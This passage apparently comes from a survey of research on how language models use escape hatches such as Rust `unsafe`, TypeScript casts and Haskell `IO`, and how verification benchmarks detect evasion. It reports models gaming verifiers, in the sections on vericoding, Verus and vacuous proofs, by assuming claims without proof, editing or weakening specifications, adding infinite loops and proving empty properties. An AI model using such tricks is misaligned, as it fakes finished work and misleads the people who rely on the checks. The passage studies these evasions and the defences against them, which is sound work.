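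| | Unsafe lines, first draft | Unsafe lines, after second step | First draft, per 1,000 lines of C | After second step, per 1,000 lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 223 | 32 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 284 | 42 | 43 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 626 | 357 | 96 | 55 |

The two GPT-4 models removed about 85 percent of their unsafe lines when told to, so most of the `unsafe` in their first drafts was probably unnecessary. GPT-4o's version of `cat` went from 97 unsafe lines to 2. The reasoning model o3-mini removed 43 percent overall but added unsafe lines to some programs, going from 52 to 66 in `cat` and from none to 12 in `pwd`.

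Bedell and colleagues counted unsafe code but did not measure whether the programs still worked, and a translation that leaves out a feature also loses that feature's unsafe lines. Some of the programs did not compile. The compiler errors they counted include the one for an unsafe operation outside an `unsafe` block, which appears if a model deletes the keyword but leaves the operation in place. After the second step, o3-mini's `tail` had 14 errors in that category, up from 3. By o3-mini's own count, risky pointer operations had dropped from 29 to 14. It also often put a line forbidding all `unsafe` code at the top of a file that still contained `unsafe` blocks, which Rust's compiler rejects.

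All three models are old, and coding agents now translate whole projects. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems, including its own, RustPrint, on eight C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines. RustPrint's agents first write documentation for the C project, then write Rust from it, and they have a tool that lists any remaining `unsafe` code. Self-Repair is an earlier method that has a model fix its own errors.

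| | Files containing `unsafe` (%) | Projects that compiled | Features preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 100 | 8 of 8 | not measured |
| Claude Code | 8.9 | 8 of 8 | 49 to 53 |
| Self-Repair with GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 0 of 8 | not measured |
| RustPrint with GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 8 of 8 | 97.8 |

Self-Repair's low rate isn't useful evidence, because none of its projects compiled. Claude Code's rate could also be misleading. Its translations had only about half of the original features, according to a language model's comparison of the documentation. Full translations might have contained more `unsafe`, particularly if Claude Code skipped the parts that are hardest to write safely. On the available numbers, models use `unsafe` far less often than C2Rust does. None of these studies compares the models with human programmers who translated the same code.

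### Kernel programs that avoid the typed library

A file can also contain the right amount of `unsafe` in the wrong places. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) studied *eBPF* programs, which Linux runs inside its kernel, for instance to record which files other programs open. The kernel first checks each eBPF program with a *verifier*, which rejects programs that access forbidden memory or might never stop. Programmers can write eBPF programs in Rust with the Aya library, whose typed functions prevent mistakes that the verifier allows, such as copying more text than a string contains. But Aya also has low-level functions that work much as they do in C, which programs can call from `unsafe` blocks.

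As in an effect-typed language, a program can use the typed interface or bypass it, and either version passes the basic check. But Aya's types don't describe side effects in general.

Many eBPF programs have settings that the user fills in before the program starts, such as the number of the process to watch. Here are two ways to read one in Aya:

```rust
// goes around the typed interface
static TARGET_PID: i32 = 0;
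let pid = unsafe { core::ptr::read_volatile(&TARGET_PID) };

// uses the typed interface
static TARGET_PID: Global<i32> = Global::new(0);
let pid = TARGET_PID.load();
```

Both versions compile and pass the verifier. Dasu and colleagues warn that with the raw version, the program can silently use the default value, 0, instead of the number the user entered.

Every model they tested produced programs that passed the verifier but went around the typed interface. They looked for such cases in 152 translations:

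- Nearly half read a setting through `read_volatile`.
- Twenty-one (14 percent) discarded the result of a function that can fail.
- Ten (7 percent) called the kernel's functions in the raw C style or copied a fixed number of bytes from a string.

The C program `slabratetop` copies 32 bytes from a kernel string that may be shorter, so it can also expose whatever follows the string in memory. A model's Rust version made the same fixed-size copy and ignored any error from it. Discarding a result this way needs no escape hatch, and is the same fault as a handler that discards an error.

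To find out how common such problems were, Dasu and colleagues had four coding agents translate 51 C programs into Rust. Each agent worked until it had a program that compiled and that it judged equivalent to the original. A script then checked the result against a list of rules for using Aya safely, which allow small `unsafe` blocks where Aya requires them.

With Claude Opus 4.6, 49 of the 51 programs passed the verifier, but only 18 passed the safety check. The kernel would therefore accept at least 31 programs that broke a safety rule. The other three agents each had 19 to 23 programs pass the safety check. Together, the four agents passed it in 81 of 204 cases, or 40 percent.

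Dasu and colleagues did not apply these rules to Aya programs written by people, so there is no human baseline. The original C programs give a rough idea of how carefully their human authors handled errors. Across 115 programs, Dasu and colleagues found 137 places where the code ignored the result of a function that can fail.

### What happened when a script reported the violations

The HEIMDALL system returns such violations to the model. It first compiles each translation with extra rules that reject, for example, an unnecessary `unsafe` block or one without an explanatory comment. If the kernel's verifier also accepts the program, a script searches the source code for forbidden patterns, ignoring comments. When the script finds one, it sends the model the rule's name, a message and the matching lines, and the model tries again. Finally, another tool tries to prove that the Rust program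 behaves like the C program.

Dasu and colleagues built two versions. In the scripted version, a program runs the steps in order, and the model only writes code. In the agent version, a coding agent can also read files, search Aya's source code and run its own commands. The table shows how many of the 51 programs passed the safety check.

| | Agent without HEIMDALL | Scripted HEIMDALL | Agent with HEIMDALL |
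|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 43 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 43 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 49 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 | not run | 45 |

With HEIMDALL, 91 percent of the programs passed, compared with 40 percent without it. The Claude models did better as agents than in the scripted version, while GPT-5.4 did worse, and Dasu and colleagues observed that it tended to give up early. With Opus as an agent, the average program cost $3.94 and took 23 minutes, compared with $1.23 and 5 minutes without HEIMDALL, though much of the extra time may have gone into proving that the programs were equivalent.

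Other results suggest that the models did more than rearrange their code to satisfy the script. Dasu and colleagues proved that 50 of the 51 Opus programs were equivalent to the C versions, up from 11 without HEIMDALL. In a larger run with Opus, they proved equivalence for 109 of 115 programs. The proofs assume that kernel calls succeed and that unwritten memory reads as zero, so they cover normal operation but not what happens after an error.

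Some of the gain may come from HEIMDALL's translation prompt rather than its feedback. The prompt included a list of Aya's functions and a complete working example, which the agents without HEIMDALL did not get. Testing an agent with this material but no safety check would show how much the material helps. The safety rules are also written by hand, and Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cover every way around Aya's types. A 98 percent pass rate means that the model follows these particular rules when a tool points out each violation.

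The improvement doesn't show up in counts of `unsafe`. Opus's programs averaged 19.7 unsafe operations both with and without HEIMDALL, and Sonnet's average went from 18.0 to 17.9 with it. The models still needed `unsafe` to call certain kernel functions, but they stopped using it where Aya had a typed alternative.

Simple counts can also make a model look more careful than it is. GPT-5.4's programs contained 6.3 unsafe operations on average without HEIMDALL, about a third of Opus's figure. This is mainly because GPT-5.4 wrote a small function around a call that reads kernel memory and used that function everywhere. A program that reads kernel memory ten times this way has one unsafe operation in its source, while Opus's version would have ten, even though both programs do the same thing when they run.

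### 13,365 `unsafe` blocks in Bun

The largest example comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had many memory bugs. In 2026 he had Claude rewrite it in Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

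Claude converted Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies running at once, according to the Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026). The new code passed the existing tests on six platforms before the team merged it, and the team did not delete or skip any tests. About 4 percent of the Rust code, or 27,000 lines, was inside `unsafe`. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* gives the total as 780,000 lines of Rust.

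Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the project labels as AI-generated, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks a week after the merge. That is about 17 per 1,000 lines, and the blocks average two lines each. The audit attributes two thirds of them to performance, the port from Zig, or calls to C code. It concludes that most of the blocks can be removed.

These figures limit how many of the `unsafe` blocks the C code can have required. Calls to C account for less than two thirds of the blocks, because that total includes two other causes. If most blocks can be removed, then fewer than half are necessary for any reason, including calls to C. Both limits depend on an AI's judgement of AI-written code, and removing a block is the only sure way to find out whether it was necessary.

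Much of the `unsafe` probably results from a human decision to translate the Zig code closely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that before the rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to turn Zig patterns into similar Rust patterns. Claude saved the result as a guide for the port. Root.cz reports that the new code deliberately resembles the old so that programmers can compare the two. A close translation of code that manages its own memory will naturally contain raw pointers. Counting all 13,365 blocks as evasions would blame the model for following instructions. The project had also planned to clean up the code later.

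The Bun team chose other Rust-based JavaScript runtimes as its baseline. These are more suitable than C2Rust because people wrote much of the runtimes' code. The audit found that the rate of `unsafe` use depends on how closely a project works with C code. Bun's 17 uses per 1,000 lines would be alarming in a price calculator but are less surprising in Bun, which is built around a large C++ library.

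Rust code that calls C can keep its `unsafe` blocks inside ordinary functions, just as `total` hid the call to `sum_cents` in the shop example. In *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026), agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote Rust interfaces of this kind for libgit2, a Git library, and ffmpeg, a collection of video tools, covering about 42 percent of each. In the part that programmers are meant to use, 1.6 percent of libgit2's public functions and 0.4 percent of ffmpeg's were marked `unsafe`.

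A function not marked `unsafe` can still have mistakes in the unsafe code inside it. Momeu and colleagues' reviewing agents found and fixed 8 such defects in the libgit2 interface and 13 in the ffmpeg one, each of which could let ordinary Rust code corrupt memory or cause similar faults. Human programmers make these mistakes too. Momeu and colleagues cite a study that found 46 cases of undefined or unwanted behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign code. People presumably wrote most of those libraries by hand.

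### Casts in TypeScript

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its compiler checks them before the program runs. Programmers can silence it with the type `any`, which switches off checking for a value, with a type assertion such as `as number[]`, or with the comment `// @ts-ignore`. The following code downloads a list of prices and adds them up:

```ts
const response = await fetch("/prices.json");
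const prices = (await response.json()) as number[];
const total = prices.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0);
```

The assertion `as number[]` makes the compiler treat the file's contents as numbers, but nothing checks that they are. If the file contains the strings "1250" and "300", JavaScript joins them and `total` becomes "01250300", although its type is still `number`. Checking each element with `typeof` before adding it would prevent this.

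Searching for `any` and `as` gives only a rough count of escape hatches. It misses `const prices: number[] = await response.json()`, which the compiler accepts without checking that the data is an array of numbers, because `response.json()` returns a value of type `any`. It also wrongly counts `as const`, which makes a type stricter.

The studies of Rust translation don't show whether agents cast more often than people do in TypeScript. A researcher could compare the two using AIDev, a public collection of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project) that coding agents have opened on GitHub. The measure could be the number of casts added per 1,000 new lines, compared with human pull requests to the same projects. The tasks would have to be of the same kind, because handling network data needs more casts than changing a page's layout. It would also be better to use the first version of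 each pull request, since reviewers may ask for casts to be removed before they accept it.

Even a careful count of casts would be indirect evidence about effects. TypeScript doesn't track effects, so a function that returns a `number` can also write to a file without any cast. If agents used casts much more than people do, that would show a habit of silencing type checkers, which might carry over to effect checkers.

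### What to count in Haskell

Lang and colleagues' FPEval script counted `let` and `if` in Haskell programs, but not escape hatches. Endoh published the Git clones that Claude wrote in Haskell, but did not measure how much of their code is in `IO`. Neither study therefore gives a rate for `unsafePerformIO` or `unsafeCoerce`, which treats a value of one type as if it had another type, without checking.

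Searching FPEval's programs for these functions would probably find very few, just as GPT-4o mini rarely used `unsafe` for LeetCode puzzles in Rust. The puzzles give a model no side effects to hide, so Endoh's Git clones are better material. They would also show how often the model used `IO` where it wasn't needed, as in this function:

```haskell
parsePrice :: String -> IO Int
parsePrice line = return (read line)
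```

`parsePrice` only converts text to a number, so `String -> Int` would be enough. A researcher could count the functions in each program that have `IO` in their type but perform no input or output, directly or through other functions. Dividing that count by the total number of functions with `IO` in their type gives the share that don't need it. In programs that use the effectful library, the researcher would look for `IOE`, which permits any `IO` action. Published Haskell packages of similar size and purpose could serve as the human baseline.

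### Why models use escape hatches

Of the possible causes of escape-hatch use, translation from unsafe code has the best evidence. GPT-4o mini copied a C program's global variables into its first Rust draft, and Bun's porting guide instructed Claude to stay close to the Zig original. Some of the strangest Rust code in HEIMDALL probably has the same origin. One translation used `transmute`, Rust's most drastic cast, to turn the number 5 into a function, then called it. The standard C header for eBPF defines the kernel's functions the same way, by casting a number to a function pointer. The raw `read_volatile` calls may also be literal translations, since C programs of this kind usually declare their settings as `const volatile`.

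If copying the source were the main cause, models should use less `unsafe` when they work from a description of the program. Le-Anh and colleagues believe this helps RustPrint, and the comparison with Self-Repair, which translates the code directly, partly supports them. With the open model Kimi K2, 3.8 percent of RustPrint's files contained `unsafe`, compared with 15.1 percent of Self-Repair's. With GPT-5.4, the difference was small, at 1.5 and 2.3 percent. RustPrint's agents also had a tool that flagged `unsafe` code, so either the tool or the description could explain the gap.

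Models also seem to fall back on habits from their training when they don't know the proper alternative. In HEIMDALL's run on 115 programs, 40 of the main agent's 71 requests to helper agents were to look up how Aya works. When Opus had no guide to Aya and no feedback, only 18 of its 51 programs passed the safety check, but it had no trouble using the typed functions once it knew what the rules required. It seems more likely that Opus didn't know the rules than that it was trying to avoid them. Some of the habit may also come from public Rust code, where `unsafe` is common. Nobody has separated these two causes by testing models on libraries they know well.

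The idea that models use escape hatches to get code to compile is the most commonly mentioned explanation, but it has the least support so far. Repeated errors in AdaTrans did not lead to more `unsafe`, and in HEIMDALL the typed versions compiled just as well as the raw ones. A proper test would save every version of a program and count how often a model adds an escape hatch right after the compiler rejects its code, including workarounds such as `Box::leak` that contain no `unsafe`.

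For effect types, the nearest equivalent of translating C is translating Python. A literal Haskell version of the Python price-list function would do its arithmetic inside `IO`. A search for escape hatches would miss this because the code would contain none. Nothing in the Python code suggests moving the arithmetic into a pure function.

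## What models do when escape hatches are forbidden

With HEIMDALL's rule check, models followed Aya's safety rules far more often, but no one seems to have run a similar experiment with an effect checker. The closest parallel is code that comes with a proof, where researchers have to ban escape hatches to get meaningful results.

Dafny, Verus and Lean are languages in which a tool checks proofs about programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus adds a verifier to Rust, and Lean is a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. In each, a programmer can write a *specification*, a formal statement of what a function must do. The tool accepts the function only if it can establish that the code meets the specification for every possible input. This Dafny method finds the lowest price in a list:

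```dafny
method Cheapest(prices: seq<int>) returns (low: int)
  requires |prices| > 0
  ensures low in prices
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |prices| ==> low <= prices[i]
{
  low := prices[0];
  for i := 1 to |prices|
    invariant low in prices
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> low <= prices[j]
  {
    if prices[i] < low { low := prices[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line means the caller must pass a non-empty list. The two `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, guarantees that the result comes from the list and that no price in the list is lower. The `invariant` lines are hints that Dafny needs to prove the postconditions. They describe what is true before and after each pass through the loop.

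Verification languages mechanically check code against a specification, much as effect-typed languages check it against an effect signature, and they also have documented escape hatches. A programmer can write `assume` in Dafny and Verus, or `sorry` in Lean, to make the checker accept a claim without proof. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that Verus has such features so that programmers can state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, much like the call to a C library in the Rust version of `total`.

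Verification is harder than effect typing, which limits the comparison. Koka can infer a function's effects, but Verus often needs hints like the invariants above, as Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. Finding these hints can take more thought than writing the code. Success rates in verification languages therefore probably understate how well a model would handle effect signatures, and a model that can't find a proof has more reason to take a shortcut. The kinds of shortcut, and the ways to catch them, should carry over to effect-typed languages better than the rates.

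### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define *vericoding* as writing code and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean) from sources including programming puzzles, the NumPy documentation and earlier verification benchmarks. They deleted any existing code and proofs and left marked gaps for the model to fill. For most tasks, the model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

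They tested nine models from 2025 on more than 2,100 tasks in each language and kept one large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications separate.

| | Best single model (%) | Solved by at least one of nine models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2 |
| Verus | 30.9 (GPT-5) | 44.3 |
| Lean | 17.9 (GPT-5) | 26.8 |

The paper's headline figures of 82, 44 and 27 percent come from the last column, so they overstate what any one model can do. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny because it distinguishes mathematical numbers from machine integers, which can overflow, and because models have less Verus code to learn from. They attribute the low Lean score mostly to models having trained on mathematical theorems rather than on proofs about code. Dafny and Verus also hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean programmer usually has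 to choose the steps. An effect checker automates even more of this work than Dafny does.

The prompts told models not to use bypasses, although the Lean prompt allowed unfinished proofs in early attempts. A script then searched the new code for known bypasses, and the proof checker ran separately. A task counted as solved only if both accepted the file. If the script found a bypass, the model received this as an error to fix, like any other. Bursuc and colleagues based the script partly on tricks they had seen models use, and they describe four kinds of evasion:

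- The model tells the checker to take a claim on trust. The script rejects this.
- The model replaces a postcondition with one that is always true. It can't do this if it may only fill the gaps.
- The model copies its code from a specification that already spells out the computation. The benchmark prevents this only in part, and Bursuc and colleagues consider it the specification writer's responsibility.
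- The model hides the specification from the checker by turning it into a comment. They anticipated this, but no model tried it.

The paper doesn't report how often the script rejected a program, so we can't tell how much higher the success rates would have been without it. A manual inspection of five successful programs for each language and source, at most 125 in total, found no evasions that the script had missed. But about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from a different language.

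In one Lean task, a model had to write a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but the specification was too weak to ensure this. It required the result to be sorted, and required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. The model returned an empty list for every input and proved that this met the specification. For the input [5, 3, 5], the number 5 is not in the empty result and does not occur once there, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. The proof is valid and contains no escape hatch, but a single ordinary test would have exposed the mistake in the specification.

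### Two checks for Verus proofs

Di and colleagues needed a ban to protect their training data. They used language models to produce 6.9 million Rust programs with Verus proofs for training a smaller model. They report that small models are especially prone to writing proofs that Verus accepts without fully verifying the code, and that the model cheats more and more if such proofs stay in the training data. They don't give rates for either claim.

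The most common evasion Di and colleagues saw was changing the specification. In one case, a model turned a function's promise into a condition on its caller, as if a function meant to check a list for negative prices accepted only lists without any. To catch such changes, they compute a short fingerprint of each function's specification before and after the model's work, and reject the program if a fingerprint has changed or a function is missing. A second check rejects any places the model has added where the program accepts a claim without proof.

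In a third evasion, which got past both, a model put an infinite loop before the end of a function. Code after such a loop never runs, so Verus at the time accepted any claim about the function's result. Verus's developers closed this gap by requiring a proof that each loop terminates. Koka would show such a loop in the function's type as the effect `div`.

When Di and colleagues updated their data to the new version of Verus, the number of verified programs fell from 7.7 to 6.9 million. The drop must include programs that contained no cheats, because the new version also renamed parts of its library, and a language model had to write the missing arguments about loops.

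Strelbytska and colleagues use the same two kinds of check on harder material. They translated descriptions of distributed systems from the modelling language TLA+ into Verus and had agents prove properties of them. The first check, a program called lynette, requires everything that defines the task to stay identical, including the definitions that a specification relies on. It ignores the proofs so that a model can use any proof method. The second check therefore searches the proofs for newly added escape hatches, including renamed ones. The agent that writes the proofs also runs under a separate user account, so it can't approve its own work.

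### How often models edited the task

Strelbytska and colleagues also tested 11 models without their full agent system, on 40 TLA+ tasks and on VerusBench, an older set of 150 short functions. Each model had three runs per task, with up to ten verification attempts per run. For tasks that a model never solved, the researchers classified how each run ended. The last column of the table gives the share of those runs in which Verus accepted the final program only because the model had changed the code or specification it was supposed to verify.

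| | VerusBench tasks solved (%) | TLA+ tasks solved (%) | VerusBench runs on unsolved tasks | Of these, ended with an edited task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 97.3 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 21 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.7 | 82.5 | 51 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.3 | 75.0 | 66 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.7 | 17.5 | 114 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.3 | 0 | 318 | 2 |

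Across all 11 models, about 53 of these 1,065 VerusBench runs (5 percent) ended with an edited task. The share was 0 to 1 percent on the TLA+ tasks, where the model returned only the body of the proof and the test harness put the original task back around it. This suggests that a model with no chance to edit the task rarely finds another way to change it. It is the closest available substitute for a before-and-after comparison for Verus, but it isn't controlled, because the TLA+ tasks are about 80 times longer and contain little ordinary code. Some of the VerusBench edits may also have been innocent, since a model that rewrote a loop to make it easier to verify would fail the check too.

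The weakest model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, seldom ended a run with an edited task, even though it had the most failed runs. Most of its final programs had syntax errors, so editing the task would not have got them past the verifier. The small models Di and colleagues used had been trained on Verus code and could at least write valid programs, which may be why cheating was a bigger problem in their work.

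The strongest models solved nearly every task with the checks in place, so the ban made little difference to them. The weaker models mostly kept submitting proofs that didn't hold, and they used up all ten attempts in 95 percent of the VerusBench runs on unsolved tasks. For these models, the ban mainly makes failures visible.

An agent under a ban can also claim that the task is impossible. Strelbytska and colleagues allowed this in their agent system, because some specifications are wrong, and had a second agent examine each claim. One task was to prove that a cluster of computers never has two leaders in the same term. The first agent declared this false and described ten steps that led to two leaders. The reviewer found that the first step was impossible, and the first agent then proved the property. The proof was correct but not useful, because the agent also found that no computer in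 a cluster of two or more could ever become a candidate in the system as described, so there was never a leader.

### Proofs of very little

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) study how often this happens. They first rebuilt a published system that writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and converts it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three sets of Python exercises.

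| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted (%) | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition (%) | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a named specification (%) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Around nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked other things, such as whether each program finishes, but had nothing to check the result against. Opus had copied the form of the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition either, and Vempaty and colleagues don't accuse it of cheating. They blame the practice of reporting the verifier's verdict as a single number. The programs were mostly correct, with 92.6 percent of those for HumanEval passing the ordinary tests.

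The middle row is a better measure of how little the proofs covered. The last row excludes good promises written directly into the function, such as "the result is twice the input", because they don't refer to a separate specification.

In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, one agent writes the specification, others write the code and proof, and a check requires each function to have a postcondition that mentions the specification. In an internal audit before they added the check, about 27 percent of the verified components failed it, although they say they would need the original records to confirm this estimate. Afterwards all 18,008 components passed, because the system now ships only those that do.

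But a postcondition can mention a specification that demands too little. Here is the cheapest-price method again, with a named specification and one promise missing:

```dafny
predicate IsCheapest(low: int, prices: seq<int>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |prices| ==> low <= prices[i]
}

method Cheapest(prices: seq<int>) returns (low: int)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |prices| ==> 0 <= prices[i]
  ensures IsCheapest(low, prices)
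{
  low := 0;
}
```

`IsCheapest` does not require the result to come from the list. No price is below 0, so 0 satisfies it for every list. The method contains no escape hatch, leaves the specification unchanged and uses it in the postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues ran their system on two sets of Rust problems. In one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) did. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the conversion from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests, but the totals don't separate them.

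A stricter check tests the specification directly by turning the postcondition into a small program, which should accept known correct answers and reject known wrong ones. `IsCheapest` would fail because it accepts the wrong answer 0 for the list [250, 300]. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check, along with one for the conditions on the caller, to the 1,316 programs in the second set that Dafny had verified and that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41 percent) passed both checks, so more than half had a specification that didn't match the task. All these results come from one model, so the rates could differ for others.

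### A file signature that restrains nothing

An effect signature can be just as empty. Koka has a built-in effect called `fsys` for access to the file system, and its library functions for reading and writing files both have it. In the two versions of `total` below, `sum-prices` is a pure function that adds up the prices in a text:

```koka
fun total( path : path ) : <fsys,exn> int
  read-text-file(path).sum-prices

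// the same signature, but the price list is empty afterwards
fun total( path : path ) : <fsys,exn> int
  val text = read-text-file(path)
  write-text-file(path, "")
  text.sum-prices
```

Both functions compile and return the right sum without an escape hatch, and their signatures are accurate. Comparing the declared effects with those the compiler infers would expose an unnecessary `io`, but here there is none to find because `fsys` is the narrowest built-in label for either body. The signature rules out network access but still allows the function to destroy the file.

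The custom effect `price-file` from the first Koka version of this task has only one operation, which reads the lines of a file, so the second body no longer compiles with `<price-file,exn>` in the signature. A model that is allowed to edit the rest of the program could still add a writing operation to `price-file` without changing the signature of `total`. A comparison of signatures would therefore have to include effect declarations, just as lynette compares the definitions behind a Verus specification.

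### Which evasions a ban removes

The evasions in proof languages have close equivalents in effect-typed code, and a ban works on only some of them.

| Kind of evasion | Equivalent with effect types | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a claim on trust | A cast or `unsafePerformIO` | A search for newly added escape hatches |
| Changing the requirement | Widening `price-file` to `io` | A comparison of signatures and effect declarations |
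| Never reaching the end | An endless loop | A stricter checker, or a signature without `div` |
| Meeting a requirement that demands too little | Emptying the price list under `fsys` | Only a better signature |
| Writing a weak requirement in the first place | Declaring `io` from the start | Only somebody who reads or tests the signature |

A language can ban escape hatches itself, as Scala's safe mode does. Only the last two rows require judgement about what the program is for. If a person writes the signatures and the model only fills in the bodies, the model has to write code that obeys the signatures or fail, and the remaining risk is unwanted behaviour that the signatures allow. If the model also writes the signatures, there is no earlier version to compare them with. The model can then declare `io`, since that is easier than finding a cast that the checks miss and a ban on escape hatches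 doesn't forbid it.

The shortcut is at least easier to find than a hidden cast, because `io` is visible in the signature. Programmers should also be able to test signatures the way Vempaty and colleagues test postconditions. For `total`, a programmer could keep two bodies that must never compile, one that writes to the price list and one that sends it to a server. With `<fsys,exn>` as the signature, the compiler would accept the first, which shows that the signature is too broad. Each test needs only a run of the compiler, but nobody seems to have tried this on signatures that models wrote.
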